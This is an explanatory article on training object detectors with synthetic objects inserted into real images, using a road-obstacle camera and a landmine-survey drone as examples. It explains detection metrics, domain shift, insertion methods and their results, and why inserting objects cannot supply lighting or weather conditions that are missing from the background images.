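# What inserting synthetic objects into training images cannot teach a detector about time of day, weather, occlusion and placement

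## Detectors, training images and changed conditions

Object detection is the computer vision task of finding objects of a given kind in an image and marking where they are. Modern detectors are neural networks trained on photographs in which people have drawn a box around every object of interest and labelled it. Training adjusts the network until its boxes match theirs. The network learns what the objects look like only in the light, in the weather and from the angles that appear in the photographs.

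Some objects rarely appear in photographs. To get more examples of them, developers often use object-level insertion, which means adding a cut-out, rendered or generated object to an existing picture and leaving the rest almost or entirely unchanged. This adds no new night scenes, fog or camera heights, all of which the detector may encounter in use.

### What a detector outputs and how to score it

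For every object it finds, a detector outputs a rectangular box, a class (such as "car" or "landmine") and a confidence, usually a number between 0 and 1. An evaluator checks each box against the one a person drew. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

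The same error in position lowers IoU more for a small object than for a large one. If a true box is 20 pixels square and the predicted box is the same size but 5 pixels too far right and 5 too low, the boxes share 225 of the 575 pixels they cover together, an IoU of 0.39. The same error on a box 200 pixels square gives an IoU of 0.91.

A detection counts as correct, a true positive, if its class is right and its IoU with a true box reaches a fixed threshold, commonly 0.5. Each true object can account for at most one true positive, as *Zephyron* (2026), a design study for a reconnaissance robot, specifies in its evaluation plan, so a second box on the same object is an error. Any detection without a match is a false positive, and any true object without a match is a false negative. Two ratios follow:

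- precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives), the share of the detector's boxes that are right;
- recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives), the share of the objects present that the detector finds.

Plain accuracy is not useful here because it requires a count of true negatives and, as *A Robust Deep Learning Framework for Prominence Detection through Composite Feature Representations* (2026) points out, nobody labels the image regions that contain no objects.

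Suppose a set of test pictures contains five landmines and a detector outputs six boxes. The table lists the boxes in order of confidence and shows a running score.

| Confidence | IoU with a true mine | Correct at IoU 0.5? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.82 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0 (a stone) | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
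| 0.60 | 0.58 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.45 | 0.35 (badly placed) | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.30 | 0.66 | yes | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

An operator who keeps only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5 gets a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.60, which leaves two mines unreported. Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 recovers one of them but adds another false alarm.

Average precision (AP) sums up the trade-off in one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall. For each level of recall, the usual convention takes the highest precision that the detector reaches at that level or above. In the example this is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.40, then 0.75 up to 0.60, then 0.67 up to 0.80, and zero beyond, because the detector does not find the fifth mine at any cut-off. The area is 0.40 × 1.00 + 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.67, or about 0.68. This is AP50, the AP at an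 IoU threshold of 0.5.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes. Many evaluators also average over IoU thresholds. *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms* gives AP50 as the score of the PASCAL VOC benchmark, and the mean over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 as the main score of COCO, a later benchmark of everyday scenes. Under COCO's stricter scheme, the six boxes above score about 0.32 instead of 0.68, because the looser boxes no longer count as correct as the threshold rises. Authors write "mAP" for both scores, so two figures are comparable only if they use the same IoU thresholds.

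AP needs no confidence cut-off, but a detector in service does. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting rip currents, uses a common method of trying several cut-offs on a validation set and keeping the one with the best F2 score (a combination of precision and recall that gives recall more weight) for the test. The cut-off therefore depends on the conditions in the validation images. If fog lowers the confidence of every box by a similar amount, the ranking and AP stay the same, but a cut-off tuned on clear days will reject objects that the detector found.

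### A road camera and a mine-search drone

One of two recurring cases is a camera on a gantry above a main road. Its developers trained the detector on images from clear days and now want it to report obstacles at any hour and in any weather. Images of cars are easy to collect, but months of footage may include only a few seconds of a ladder that has fallen off a van, and nobody will put ladders on a live motorway to get training images.

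The other is a drone that looks for landmines on the surface of the ground. Humanitarian clearance starts with surveys that narrow down where the danger is, and aerial pictures can help teams decide where to look first. They do not replace clearance, and an ordinary colour camera is of little use for finding buried mines. Surface mines are small. *Comparing Surface Landmine Object Detection Models on a New Drone Flyby Dataset* (2024) describes the Russian POM-2 and POM-3 as about the size of a soda can, which is less than one pixel across in a satellite image at 25 centimetres per pixel. A drone flies low enough to resolve them, though its camera has a wide view from arbitrary angles.

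Real pictures of mines are scarce. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to safety rules, restricted access to contaminated land and test sites, the limited availability of targets, and limits on releasing data from operations. Researchers therefore photograph inert mines, replicas or scale models. Even that requires controlled sites and extensive safety protocols, and *Diffuse the Object, Keep Its Label* (Malizia, Enting and colleagues, 2026) describes large-scale labelling as prohibitively expensive. It reports that two of the main ground-level collections together contain a few tens of thousands of labelled images, from a handful of terrain types. *AMLID* (Gallagher and Oughton, 2025) provides 12,078 labelled aerial images of 21 mine types, taken at four altitudes, in two seasons and under three lighting conditions, so that other researchers can work without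 access to live ordnance.

That coverage is generous for the field but still limited compared with the range of places where mines lie. Malizia and colleagues note that every new suspected area is in effect a new visual domain for which no labels exist.

### What goes into an image

Describing how two sets of images differ requires a list of what can vary. Safety engineers draw up such lists using a procedure called the hazard and operability study, which Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP* to work out which situations test data should cover. In the underlying model, which Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger describe in a shorter account, light travels from the source and the objects through a medium, usually air, to an observer, the camera, which forms the image. An algorithm then processes the image. Nine experts worked through this chain over a year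 and recorded more than 900 ways in which something along it could go wrong. The scheme classifies each disturbance by where it occurs in the chain. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) adopts this classification and places defocus blur, for instance, under the observer.

For inserted objects, it helps to divide the chain more finely at the object and the camera, and to leave out the algorithm, which plays no part in forming the picture.

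| Factor | What it covers | Above the road | Over the minefield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | shape, size, colour, material | a folded or extended ladder | mine type, fresh or faded casing |
| Emplacement | position, tilt, contact with the ground, partial burial, time in place | across a lane, against a barrier | flat on gravel, half sunk in mud |
| Occluders | whatever stands between object and camera | a passing lorry | grass, leaves, branches |
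| Light | direction, strength and colour of illumination | noon sun, dusk, headlamps | low sun, overcast sky |
| Weather | the state of the air and of wet or snowy surfaces | fog, spray, wet asphalt | haze, rain, snow cover |
| Camera placement | height, angle, distance | height and tilt of the gantry camera | altitude and tilt in flight |
| Sensor | lens, exposure, noise, compression | extra noise after dark | blur from the drone's motion |

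The ground behind all of these, whether soil, plants or asphalt, changes from site to site and, where plants grow, from season to season.

The factors interact. For example, a low sun and tall grass together cast thin stripes of shadow across a mine, which neither would do alone. A picture also doesn't show each factor separately, because a dark patch may be a dark object, a shadow or the result of a short exposure.

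### Domain shift

*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) puts this into a form that is useful for reasoning about training sets. The paper splits the process that generates data into two terms, which for images amounts to

p(image, factors) = p(factors) × p(image | factors).

The second term describes how a given combination of factors turns into pixels. For photographs this is optics, which is the same in the training set as on the road. The first term describes how often each combination occurs, which the person collecting the data influences, deliberately or not. Someone who takes pictures only on weekdays in June has chosen a distribution of hours, weather and vegetation without thinking about it.

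Domain shift is a difference between the distribution of images a model was trained on and the distribution it is used on. In terms of the factors, p(factors) has changed. Conditions may change in frequency, as when rain appears in 2 per cent of the training images but 20 per cent of the images in use. The images in use may also include conditions outside the training data's support, which is the set of conditions that occur in that data at all. If the road camera's training set has no night images, night is outside its support, and adding another hundred thousand clear-day images will not change that. A shift in frequency is usually the milder problem, because the training set contains some examples of the condition and a developer can give them more weight.

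A training set needs varied combinations of factors as well as variety in each one. The 2021 paper describes a hypothetical dataset of mostly blue ellipses and red hearts. A model trained on it could tell the shapes apart by colour alone and would then fail on a red ellipse. A mine dataset can have the same flaw if the mines lie mostly on gravel and the empty pictures show mostly grass. Lekhak and colleagues warn of such correlations in surface-mine imagery and list soil texture, vegetation, shadows, terrain slope, platform motion and season among the factors that can shift.

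### Augmentation at three levels

Data augmentation means making additional training examples by altering existing ones or synthesising new ones. The new examples usually need no manual labelling, because a program that mirrors a picture, for example, can mirror its bounding boxes too. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, describe the aim as expanding the support of the training distribution. A developer can augment data at three levels.

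Some augmentation methods operate on whole images. Photometric changes alter brightness, contrast, colour, sharpness or noise, while geometric changes rotate, flip, shift, scale or shear the picture. Other methods combine several pictures. Mosaic augmentation, for example, arranges them in a grid and cuts out a crop, which weakens the association between an object and its usual background. None of these operations uses any knowledge of what the picture shows, so darkening a noon photograph leaves its shadows where they were.

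In object-level insertion, the developer adds an object to a picture or replaces one, by pasting, rendering or generating the new object. The developer directly controls the object and its position in the frame, while the background pool, the set of pictures that receive the objects, largely determines the rest.

A developer can change the whole scene by building it in 3D and rendering it with different sunlight, vegetation or camera height, or by having a generative model produce entire images. Domain randomization, which deliberately varies many such factors at once, usually works at the level of the whole scene. So does whole-image editing, which turns a daytime image into a nighttime one while keeping its objects and labels.

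The levels differ in which factors in the table they can change, so a developer who wants to close a particular gap has to pick one that can change the relevant factor. Even working at the scene level does not guarantee that the gap will close. Hofmeijer and colleagues caution that broader training data may not cover the conditions of deployment, because it is hard to foresee which variations will occur.

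### Testing inside and outside the training distribution

An in-distribution test uses pictures from the same distribution as the training pictures, with comparable backgrounds, viewpoints and capture conditions. An out-of-distribution test uses pictures in which some of these have changed. SULAND, the dataset that Lekhak and colleagues corrected, supports both. Its pictures come from a ground robot rather than a drone, but the task is the same. The in-distribution part shows two types of mine on grass and gravel in Italy, in sun, cloud and shade. The out-of-distribution part comes from the United States and differs in vegetation, slope, viewpoint, distance, and the size and colour of the mines.

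Too many things change between the two countries to tell which of them caused a difference in score. Even the share of images that contain a mine changes, from about 28 per cent of the Italian training images to about 81 per cent of the American ones in the corrected labels. This affects precision, because an image without a mine can produce false alarms but no correct detections.

Labelling test data by condition helps reveal failures that a single average could hide. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) recommends that test data carry attributes such as time and weather, in proportions based on the environment where the system will work, and reports that recent public driving datasets record them. It also allows for separate performance targets in each condition. For the road camera, this would mean one recall for clear days and another for foggy nights.

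Test images can also differ in origin. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) distinguishes natural shifts, which are tested with unmodified images, from synthetic shifts, which are made by altering existing images. For example, a natural test might use photographs taken in fog, while a synthetic test would add computed fog to clear photographs. The synthetic test is easier to control, but its value depends on how well the fog is computed.

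Training on synthetic images also creates a synthetic-to-real gap, which is the loss of accuracy when the model is used on real images. Hofmeijer and colleagues treat this gap as a special case of domain shift and trace it to differences in the appearance of objects, the environment, the sensor, the complexity of backgrounds and the composition of scenes. In the notation above, p(image | factors) differs from that of real photographs because a renderer or a paste operation does not turn factors into pixels quite as a camera does, and p(factors) may differ as well. Suppose a developer pastes mines into pictures of a field at noon and flies the drone at dusk. Some of the lost accuracy may come from edges and textures that look pasted, and better rendering can reduce that part. The rest comes from the lack of pictures taken at dusk, and using real mines in the noon pictures would not fix it.

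## How synthetic objects are inserted into real images

Object-level insertion follows much the same steps whether the object is a cut-out, a rendered 3D model or the output of a generative model.

### From object to labelled image

The road camera's developers would add a ladder to the carriageway as follows:

1. They photograph a ladder from several sides and make a mask for each picture, which is a second image that marks the pixels belonging to the ladder.
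2. They pick a background from the pool, here a frame of the empty road.
3. They choose a position, a rotation and a size. A ladder farther from the camera should look smaller, so the size has to suit the position.
4. They composite the two pictures, which means putting the ladder's pixels in place of the road's.
5. They blend the edge so that it doesn't stand out.
6. A program writes the label, which consists of the class and the smallest rectangle that encloses the mask.

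Inserting objects takes little effort because the labels are generated automatically. Agarwal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric Data Synthesis for Category-level Object Detection*, produced about 25 pasted images per second. Most of the remaining effort goes into choosing settings. *A High-Resolution Dataset for Instance Detection with Multi-View Instance Capture* (2023) reports experiments to tune the number of objects per background, their relative size, the number of generated images and the blending method.

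Automatic labels can still be wrong. If the background already contains a real ladder that nobody labelled, training penalises the detector for finding it. To avoid this, Agarwal and colleagues chose backgrounds without unlabelled target objects. If an inserted object covers one that already has a label, the program has to shrink or delete the old box.

### Which pixels change

For every pixel, compositing computes

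I′ = M·O + (1 − M)·B.

B is the background photograph, O is an image of the same size with the object at its chosen position, and M is the mask. M is 1 on the object, 0 away from it, and can be in between along a soft edge. If the ladder has a brightness of 200 at some pixel, the asphalt behind it has 80, and M is 0.5, the new pixel's brightness is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 80 = 140.

Where M is 0, the formula reduces to I′ = B, so the pixel keeps its original value. In a frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels, a ladder that covers 6,000 pixels replaces about 0.3 per cent of the picture. The sky, the road surface and the shadows of the crash barriers stay the same, as does the asphalt next to the ladder, where a real ladder would cast a shadow. To add that shadow, the developer needs an extra step that darkens B in the right place.

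Wherever M is 1, I′ = O, so the object keeps its own colours, including the effect of the light in which it was photographed or rendered.

Some blending methods go beyond this formula. Poisson blending keeps the differences between neighbouring pixels inside the object but matches the object's edge to the background's colours, which shifts the colour of the whole object towards its surroundings. Developers sometimes also blur the finished picture to imitate camera motion, which alters pixels throughout the image but doesn't change the time of day or the weather.

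### Cut-and-paste

Much of the later work builds on the method Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert presented in *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017). They worked on instance detection, which means finding a particular item, such as one brand of cereal rather than any cereal box. They used an existing collection with 600 photographs of each product, taken by five cameras, and trained a neural network to make the masks for cutting the products out. They then pasted the products at random positions, sizes and angles into 1,548 photographs of indoor scenes. This gave them about 6,000 training images, and they tested the detector on real pictures of kitchens.

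Pasting leaves small flaws along the edge of an object. Since every pasted product has such an edge, a detector can learn to look for the edge and neglect the product. Dwibedi and colleagues measured how much different kinds of blending helped:

| Blending in the training images | mAP at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|
| None | 65.9 |
| Gaussian blur along the edge | 68.9 |
| Poisson blending only | 58.4 |
| A mixture of methods | 72.4 |
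| The mixture, with each scene repeated under different blending | 73.7 |

Repeating a scene with only the blending changed trains the detector to ignore the type of edge. Poisson blending alone did worse than no blending, possibly because it alters the colours that distinguish products. The score for one brand of rice fell from 57.7 to 20.7. Distractors are pasted objects without a label, so when they are added, a pasted edge no longer guarantees that there is something to detect. Adding them raised the best mAP from 73.7 to 76.2.

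Variety in the objects also mattered. When none of the pasted objects partly covered each other, the score dropped from 73.7 to 63.1, and without unusual viewing angles it dropped to 68.3.

Real training images from the same set of kitchens did better than synthetic ones, with an mAP of 86.3 against 76.2, and the two together reached 88.8. Adding synthetic images helped more on a second dataset of indoor scenes, from which the team used no training images. On that dataset, the detector scored 41.9 when trained on the real kitchen images, 36.5 when trained on synthetic images, and 51.1 when trained on both. With only a tenth of the real images, adding the synthetic ones raised the score from 15.8 to 43.2. Dwibedi and colleagues found that the real training images showed the products from too few sides, and that the cut-outs supplied the missing views. Both tests used indoor scenes, so they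 provide no evidence about fog or nightfall.

With cut-and-paste, the developer chooses the cut-out, where it goes, how large it is, how far to rotate it within the picture and which other pasted objects overlap it. A cut-out can't show a side that nobody photographed. It also keeps its original lighting unless the developer relights it, so a ladder photographed under cloud won't have a bright side and a dark side when pasted into a sunny image. Dwibedi and colleagues acknowledged that they had ignored lighting in their images, but still reported good results.

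Label errors mostly come from the mask. If the mask misses the end of a ladder, for example, the box will be too short. When objects overlap, the box for a partly hidden object can enclose either the whole object or only its visible part. The choice should match the labels on the real images.

### Rendered 3D models

A renderer can show an object from any side and in any light, and it produces an exact mask. *Augmented Reality Meets Deep Learning for Car Instance Segmentation in Urban Scenes* (2017) proposed adding virtual objects to real street images as an alternative to building realistic virtual worlds, which takes a lot of human effort.

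An inserted object must match the photograph's perspective and lighting. For correct perspective, the virtual camera must have the same height, tilt and lens as the real one. For correct shading, the renderer needs the direction, strength and colour of the light. One source of this lighting information is a high-dynamic-range panorama, a 360-degree picture that records how bright the surroundings are in every direction. The renderer can use it as both the background and the light source.

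Agarwal and colleagues use such panoramas in their method, 3D Random Placement. They vary the position of the objects, the camera angle, the zoom and the exposure, and accept that many objects float in mid-air. They compare it with their adaptation of 3D Copy-Paste, which finds horizontal surfaces in indoor pictures with depth data, places objects on them without collisions, and estimates the lighting from the picture. The renderer also needs an invisible surface where the tabletop is, so that shadows can fall on a real table.

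The label can be wrong even though the mask is exact. A renderer has no depth information for a railing in the background photograph unless someone supplies it, so it may draw the ladder in front of a railing that should hide half of it. The box would then enclose parts of the ladder that a real camera couldn't see.

The same team also tested a version of cut-and-paste and a method called Diffusion Copy-Paste, which uses a generative model to create a new background around a group of cut-outs, guided by a reference picture. The model's own versions of the objects were often nonsensical, so the team pasted the original cut-outs back on top.

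The detector had to find toy cars, cans, snack boxes and ramen boxes in real videos. The test items were different from the training items, so it had to recognise each category. In the scheme shown here, the team trained it first on synthetic images and then on a share of the real ones. The figures, including the scores for real images alone, come from a short follow-up, *Object-Centric Data Synthesis for Category-level Object Detection (Student Abstract)* (2026).

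| Training images | No real images | 2.5% of real images | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | – | 52.5 | 57.3 | 57.7 |
| Cut-and-paste | 44.6 | 55.6 | 56.1 | 56.3 |
| Diffusion Copy-Paste | 41.2 | 60.5 | 60.2 | 58.4 |
| 3D Random Placement | 45.2 | 62.8 | 64.0 | 63.2 |
| 3D Copy-Paste | 31.1 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 54.7 |

3D Random Placement helped with every amount of real data tested, but cut-and-paste helped only with the smallest. Mixing the pasted images with 2.5 per cent of the real ones, instead of training on them in turn, lowered the score to 34.8, well below the 52.5 for the real images alone. The few hundred real images probably had little influence among so many synthetic ones.

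### Diffusion inpainting

A diffusion model is a generative model trained to remove noise from images. A text prompt or a reference photograph specifies the object to inpaint. The model starts with noise in a masked region and removes it step by step until the region shows an object that fits the surrounding picture, so compositing and blending happen in a single operation.

The model may adapt the object's brightness and colour to the scene, and it may also draw a shadow if the mask leaves room around the object. It bases both on patterns in its training images and doesn't calculate where the sun is. The developer can set the region to be filled exactly but has less control over the object's pose and details.

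Extra guidance can improve control over an object's pose. Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026), in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, also needed to control pose, though they generated whole images of military vehicles instead of inserting vehicles into real ones. They rendered 3D models, extracted the outlines and had the diffusion model follow them. This added 4.1 points of mAP when they had eight real images per class and nothing when they had 24. It also simplified labelling, because they could reuse the 3D models' bounding boxes, whereas they needed another detector to find the vehicle in images generated from text alone.

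In *Data augmentation for vehicle detection with diffusion-based object inpainting*, Snel, Eker and colleagues (2025) tested inpainting on drone images of traffic. Their 1,000 training frames contained 27,447 labelled cars but only 2,192 vans, 1,036 trucks and 417 buses. They used AnyDoor, an inpainting model that takes a reference picture of an object, to replace vehicles in these frames with synthetic buses, trucks or vans. They made between one and 20 times as many synthetic vehicles as there were real ones in the class. They measured detection performance by average precision (AP) at a lenient IoU threshold of 0.25.

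Adding ten times as many synthetic buses as real ones raised the AP for buses from 12.5 to 16.8 and the mean AP over all four classes from 23.7 to 26.2. Adding only as many synthetic buses as real ones did at least as well for buses, with an AP of 17.7. At 20 times as many, the gain for buses disappeared and results varied widely between training runs. Results were worse for vans, where adding 20 times as many synthetic ones lowered the mean AP by 8.3 points and the AP for cars by 14.5.

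Snel and colleagues think the detector confused vans with cars because they look alike. In a run with five times as many vans, the share of cars it mistook for vans rose from 2 to 6 per cent. They also note that they inserted only one vehicle per image and reused the same 1,000 frames, so the additional images offered little new context. Another possible cause is the loss of real buses, since each synthetic vehicle replaced one of the five largest vehicles in its frame, and some of those may have been buses. This would fit the drop in AP for buses in every run with added vans, but the team didn't test it.

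About one synthetic image in 25 had visible defects such as distorted shapes or missing parts. After the team trained AnyDoor further on drone footage, the rate fell to about one in 50. Such defects can also make the labels wrong, because the program labels the whole region given to the model as a van, whatever the model drew there. If the van fills only half of the region, the box is too large, and if the vehicle looks like a car, the class is wrong.

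For satellite and aerial images, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *PDA++*, combine generation with automatic placement. A segmentation model first marks where an object may go, so that no ship ends up on land. Within that area, the program gives every position x and orientation θ a score between 0 and 1:

A(x, θ) = A_geo(x) · A_struct(x, θ) · A_scale(x).

A_geo is the distance to the edge of the permitted area, divided by the largest such distance. A_struct is high if the object lines up with nearby structures, such as the edge of a runway. A_scale measures whether there is enough room for an object of that class. The program multiplies the three terms, so one low value is enough to rule out a position. A_geo favours the middle of an open area, so aircraft parked close to an edge may be rarer in the results than in reality.

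The program then gives the diffusion model the surrounding scene and the outline of the object in its planned position. The outline also serves as a label. The model generates the entire picture, using the photograph as a guide, so even the background may change slightly. The background usually changes so little, however, that it can distort measurements of quality. Dong and colleagues found that another editor, MimicBrush, scored 0.93 for similarity to the original over the whole image (1 means identical) but only 0.37 within the inserted object's region.

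In a test on 11 types of aircraft with 30 real training images per type, mAP at an IoU of 0.5 averaged 61.5 across four detectors with real images alone, 74.6 with simple copy-and-paste and 79.2 with PDA++. Copy-and-paste thus achieved about three quarters of PDA++'s improvement over real images alone. OminiControl, a general-purpose generative editor, reached only 64.4, which shows that a more advanced generator doesn't automatically make better training images.

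On radar images of ships, simple pasting lowered the average from 78.8 to 75.4, while PDA++ raised it to 82.9. A ship's appearance in a radar image depends strongly on the sensor and the viewing direction, and a pasted ship keeps the appearance it had in its original image.

### Does plausible context matter?

An object's surroundings often help to identify it. A plate is usually on a table, and an aeroplane is often in the sky. Inserting objects at random breaks these associations, and researchers disagree about how much harm this does.

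Dwibedi and colleagues argued that detectors depend more on how an object and its immediate edge look than on where the object is in the scene. Their method, which placed products at random, gave an mAP of 76.2, against 51.7 for an earlier method that put them on tables and counters, although the two methods used different backgrounds. In a poster, they limit the claim to "feature rich" items, which have distinctive details. A printed cereal box has far more of these details than a ladder.

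Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid (2018), in *Modeling Visual Context is Key to Augmenting Object Detection Datasets*, obtained the opposite result for whole categories such as boats and tables. They had 1,464 training images and trained a separate detector for each of 20 categories. Random pasting lowered the average AP from about 58 to 56.9. AP rose by about 6 points for birds, which appear in many settings, but fell by almost 16 for tables.

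They then trained a network to use the surroundings of a blanked-out box to predict which category belongs inside it. For each new background, the network rated 200 random boxes, and the program pasted objects only into highly rated boxes. This raised the average to 62.0.

Poor edges could have caused the losses from random pasting, so Dvornik and colleagues ran two checks on five categories. In one, they enlarged each object slightly and pasted it back where it came from, which gave it an artificial edge but the right context. In the other, they used only objects pasted into random scenes. The per-category scores average 50.7 for ordinary training, 51.6 for the enlarged objects and 33.8 for the objects in random scenes. (The paper gives an average of 48.7 for ordinary training, which doesn't match its per-category scores.) The artificial edges did no measurable harm, so the missing context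 is the more likely cause.

*Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation* (2020) again supports random pasting. It reports significant improvements over strong baselines in outlining each object on two large benchmarks, COCO and LVIS.

The amount of real data may explain much of the disagreement. With many real images, a detector sees plenty of objects in their normal surroundings, and the pasted ones only add variety. The results of Dvornik and colleagues fit this explanation. When they trained one detector on all 20 categories, which gave it about 20 times as much labelled data, their method's advantage over ordinary training shrank from 4.0 points to 1.3.

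More recent comparisons don't isolate the effect of placement. Agarwal and colleagues report better results with floating objects than with objects on surfaces, and suggest that restricting objects to surfaces reduced the variety of views. But the two methods also used different backgrounds and lighting. PDA++ outperforms simple pasting, but it differs in both placement and appearance, so the improvement can't be attributed to placement alone.

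The most important consideration for a developer is where the object will appear in practice. A fallen ladder lies on the road, so pasting one into the sky wastes training images at best. Images taken straight down from a drone show almost nothing but ground, so even a random position for a mine is often plausible.

### What each method controls

The table compares the three methods by the factors a developer can set. "Background pool" means that the chosen photograph determines the factor.

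| Factor | Cut-and-paste | Rendered 3D model | Diffusion inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object and viewing angle | only items and sides that someone photographed | any modelled shape, from any side | reference picture or prompt; details may change |
| Position and size in the picture | free choice | free choice | set by the masked region |
| Contact with the ground | approximate, through position and rotation | exact if the surface is known | left to the model |
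| Occluders | other pasted objects | other rendered objects | hard to specify |
| Light on the object | fixed by the source photograph | free choice, but must match the background | left to the model |
| Shadow on the scene | needs an extra step | computed if the renderer has a stand-in surface | possible within the masked region |
| Light, weather and season of the scene | background pool | background pool | background pool |
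| Camera placement | background pool | background pool, apart from turning and zooming within a panorama | background pool |
| Source of the label | mask of the cut-out | exact rendered mask | requested region or outline |

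## Why insertion leaves the environment unchanged

Whichever insertion method a developer uses, the background photograph sets the environment, which means the factors that act on the whole scene, chiefly light, weather and season. The case against relying on insertion to close an environmental gap runs as follows:

1. Insertion takes its backgrounds from an existing pool of images.
2. Using some backgrounds more often than others changes how common a condition is in the training set, but a condition that never occurs in the pool still never occurs.
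3. Detectors lose accuracy in conditions that their training images lacked.
4. So insertion alone does not close an environmental gap.

The statements about the pool follow from how insertion works. The statement about accuracy needs experiments that measure whether accuracy falls and by how much.

### Counting conditions

Let p_pool(e) be the share of pool images in condition e, such as day, night or fog. Let w(e) be how often the developer uses a background from that condition, relative to the others. The share of condition e in the finished training set is

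p_train(e) = w(e) · p_pool(e) / Σ w(c) · p_pool(c),

where the sum runs over all conditions c. If p_pool(fog) is 0, then p_train(fog) is 0 for every choice of weights.

Suppose the road camera's developers have 1,000 images, of which 950 were taken by day, 50 at night and none in fog. A ladder appears in 100 of the day images. The developers insert a ladder into each of the other 900 images, 850 from the day and 50 from the night. They then use each night image 19 times, so night images become as common as day images.

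| Condition | Images in the pool | With a ladder at the start | With a ladder after insertion | After repeating the night images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 950 | 100 | 950 | 950 |
| Night | 50 | 0 | 50 | 950 |
| Fog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Insertion did achieve something at night. At the start, every picture with a ladder was a day picture, so a detector could have learned to treat darkness as a sign that no ladder is present. Ladders in the night pictures remove that association. If the developers had filled only the day pictures, they would have made it stronger. (In practice they should also leave some pictures empty, since the camera will mostly film a road without ladders.)

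### Support, frequency and coupling

Fog in this example is missing from the support of the training set, and only new images can add it.

Night images are in the training set, but they make up only 5% of it. If half the images in use are taken at night, the standard correction weights each training image by p_use(e) / p_train(e). This is 0.5/0.05 = 10 for a night image and 0.5/0.95 = 0.53 for a day image. The training set has no fog images, so p_train(e) is zero for fog and the weight is undefined.

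The correction makes averages noisier, because 50 images now carry half of the total weight. The effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each image's weight and the sums run over all images. It is about 190 here, so averages over the weighted set fluctuate about as much as averages over 190 equally weighted images. Inserting a different ladder each time a night image repeats adds variety in ladders, but the headlamps, reflections and dark corners still come from the same 50 photographs.

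The table doesn't show a third fault, which is missing coupling. Coupling is the effect of the scene on the object's pixels and of the object on the scene's pixels, such as haze over a distant ladder or the ladder's shadow on the asphalt. The 50 new night images will lack it if the developers cut their ladders out of day pictures and pasted them in unchanged. In the notation for domain shift, p(factors) has improved because ladders now occur at night, but p(image | factors) is wrong because no camera would record a sunlit ladder on a dark road. A detector trained on these images might learn to detect objects that are much brighter than their surroundings and then miss a real ladder in the dark.

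Each of these faults needs its own remedy. Relighting the inserted ladder helps it match its background but adds no foggy images to the training set. Adding foggy backgrounds would supply those images, but the ladder would still need haze rendered over it.

### Detectors trained only on clear days

*Single-Domain Generalized Object Detection in Urban Scene via Cyclic-Disentangled Self-Distillation* (Wu and Deng, 2022) sets out the task of training a detector under one condition so that it works under many others. Its driving benchmark is now commonly used to measure how much worse detectors perform in conditions missing from their training images. The training set has 19,395 images taken on clear days. The test sets have 8,313 images of clear days, 26,158 of clear nights, 3,775 of foggy days, 3,501 of rain at dusk and 2,494 of rain at night. The labels cover people, riders, bicycles, motorcycles,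 cars, buses and trucks.

*RT-SDGOD* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent detectors fast enough for live video. The table gives the detectors' mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Clear day | Clear night | Fog | Dusk rain | Night rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-L | 62.7 | 48.1 | 43.0 | 40.1 | 22.4 |
| YOLOv13-L | 61.8 | 47.3 | 42.2 | 40.4 | 23.1 |
| LW-DETR-M | 61.1 | 49.1 | 42.0 | 47.1 | 29.0 |
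| D-FINE-L | 63.1 | 49.4 | 40.0 | 43.2 | 23.2 |
| DEIM-L | 64.1 | 50.3 | 43.0 | 43.6 | 24.8 |
| DEIMv2-L | 63.9 | 52.1 | 43.4 | 51.0 | 32.9 |
| RT-DETRv3-R34 | 62.8 | 46.7 | 40.1 | 39.1 | 16.9 |
| RT-DETRv4-L | 65.9 | 52.2 | 43.5 | 47.7 | 27.5 |
| RF-DETR-L | 68.6 | 56.4 | 48.2 | 52.6 | 33.5 |

Every detector scored lower in every new condition than on clear days, by 12 to 16 points on clear nights, 19 to 23 in fog, 13 to 24 in rain at dusk and 31 to 46 in rain at night. No score fell to zero, so a condition missing from training reduces accuracy without making detection impossible.

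A detector's clear-day score is a poor guide to its performance in other conditions. LW-DETR-M scored lowest on clear days but beat six of the other eight detectors in rain at night, so a developer who compared them only on clear-day pictures could easily pick the wrong one.

Most of the additional errors are missed objects. RF-DETR-L missed 8.6 per cent of objects on clear days, 11.9 per cent on clear nights, 16.9 per cent in rain at dusk, 26.7 per cent in rain at night and 28.6 per cent in fog. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues degraded clear-day images step by step to imitate worsening light and weather. The share of missed objects kept rising, while confusion between classes rose only slightly and false positives fell a little. In a mine search, missed objects are the most dangerous of these errors.

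A further experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests why. They took objects that the detectors had found with high confidence and used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that a network's output depends on most. Blocking or blurring the highlighted parts made the confidence drop sharply, while doing the same to random regions of similar size hardly changed it. The detectors therefore relied on a few small details. If darkness or fog hides those details, a detector may miss an object whose outline is still visible.

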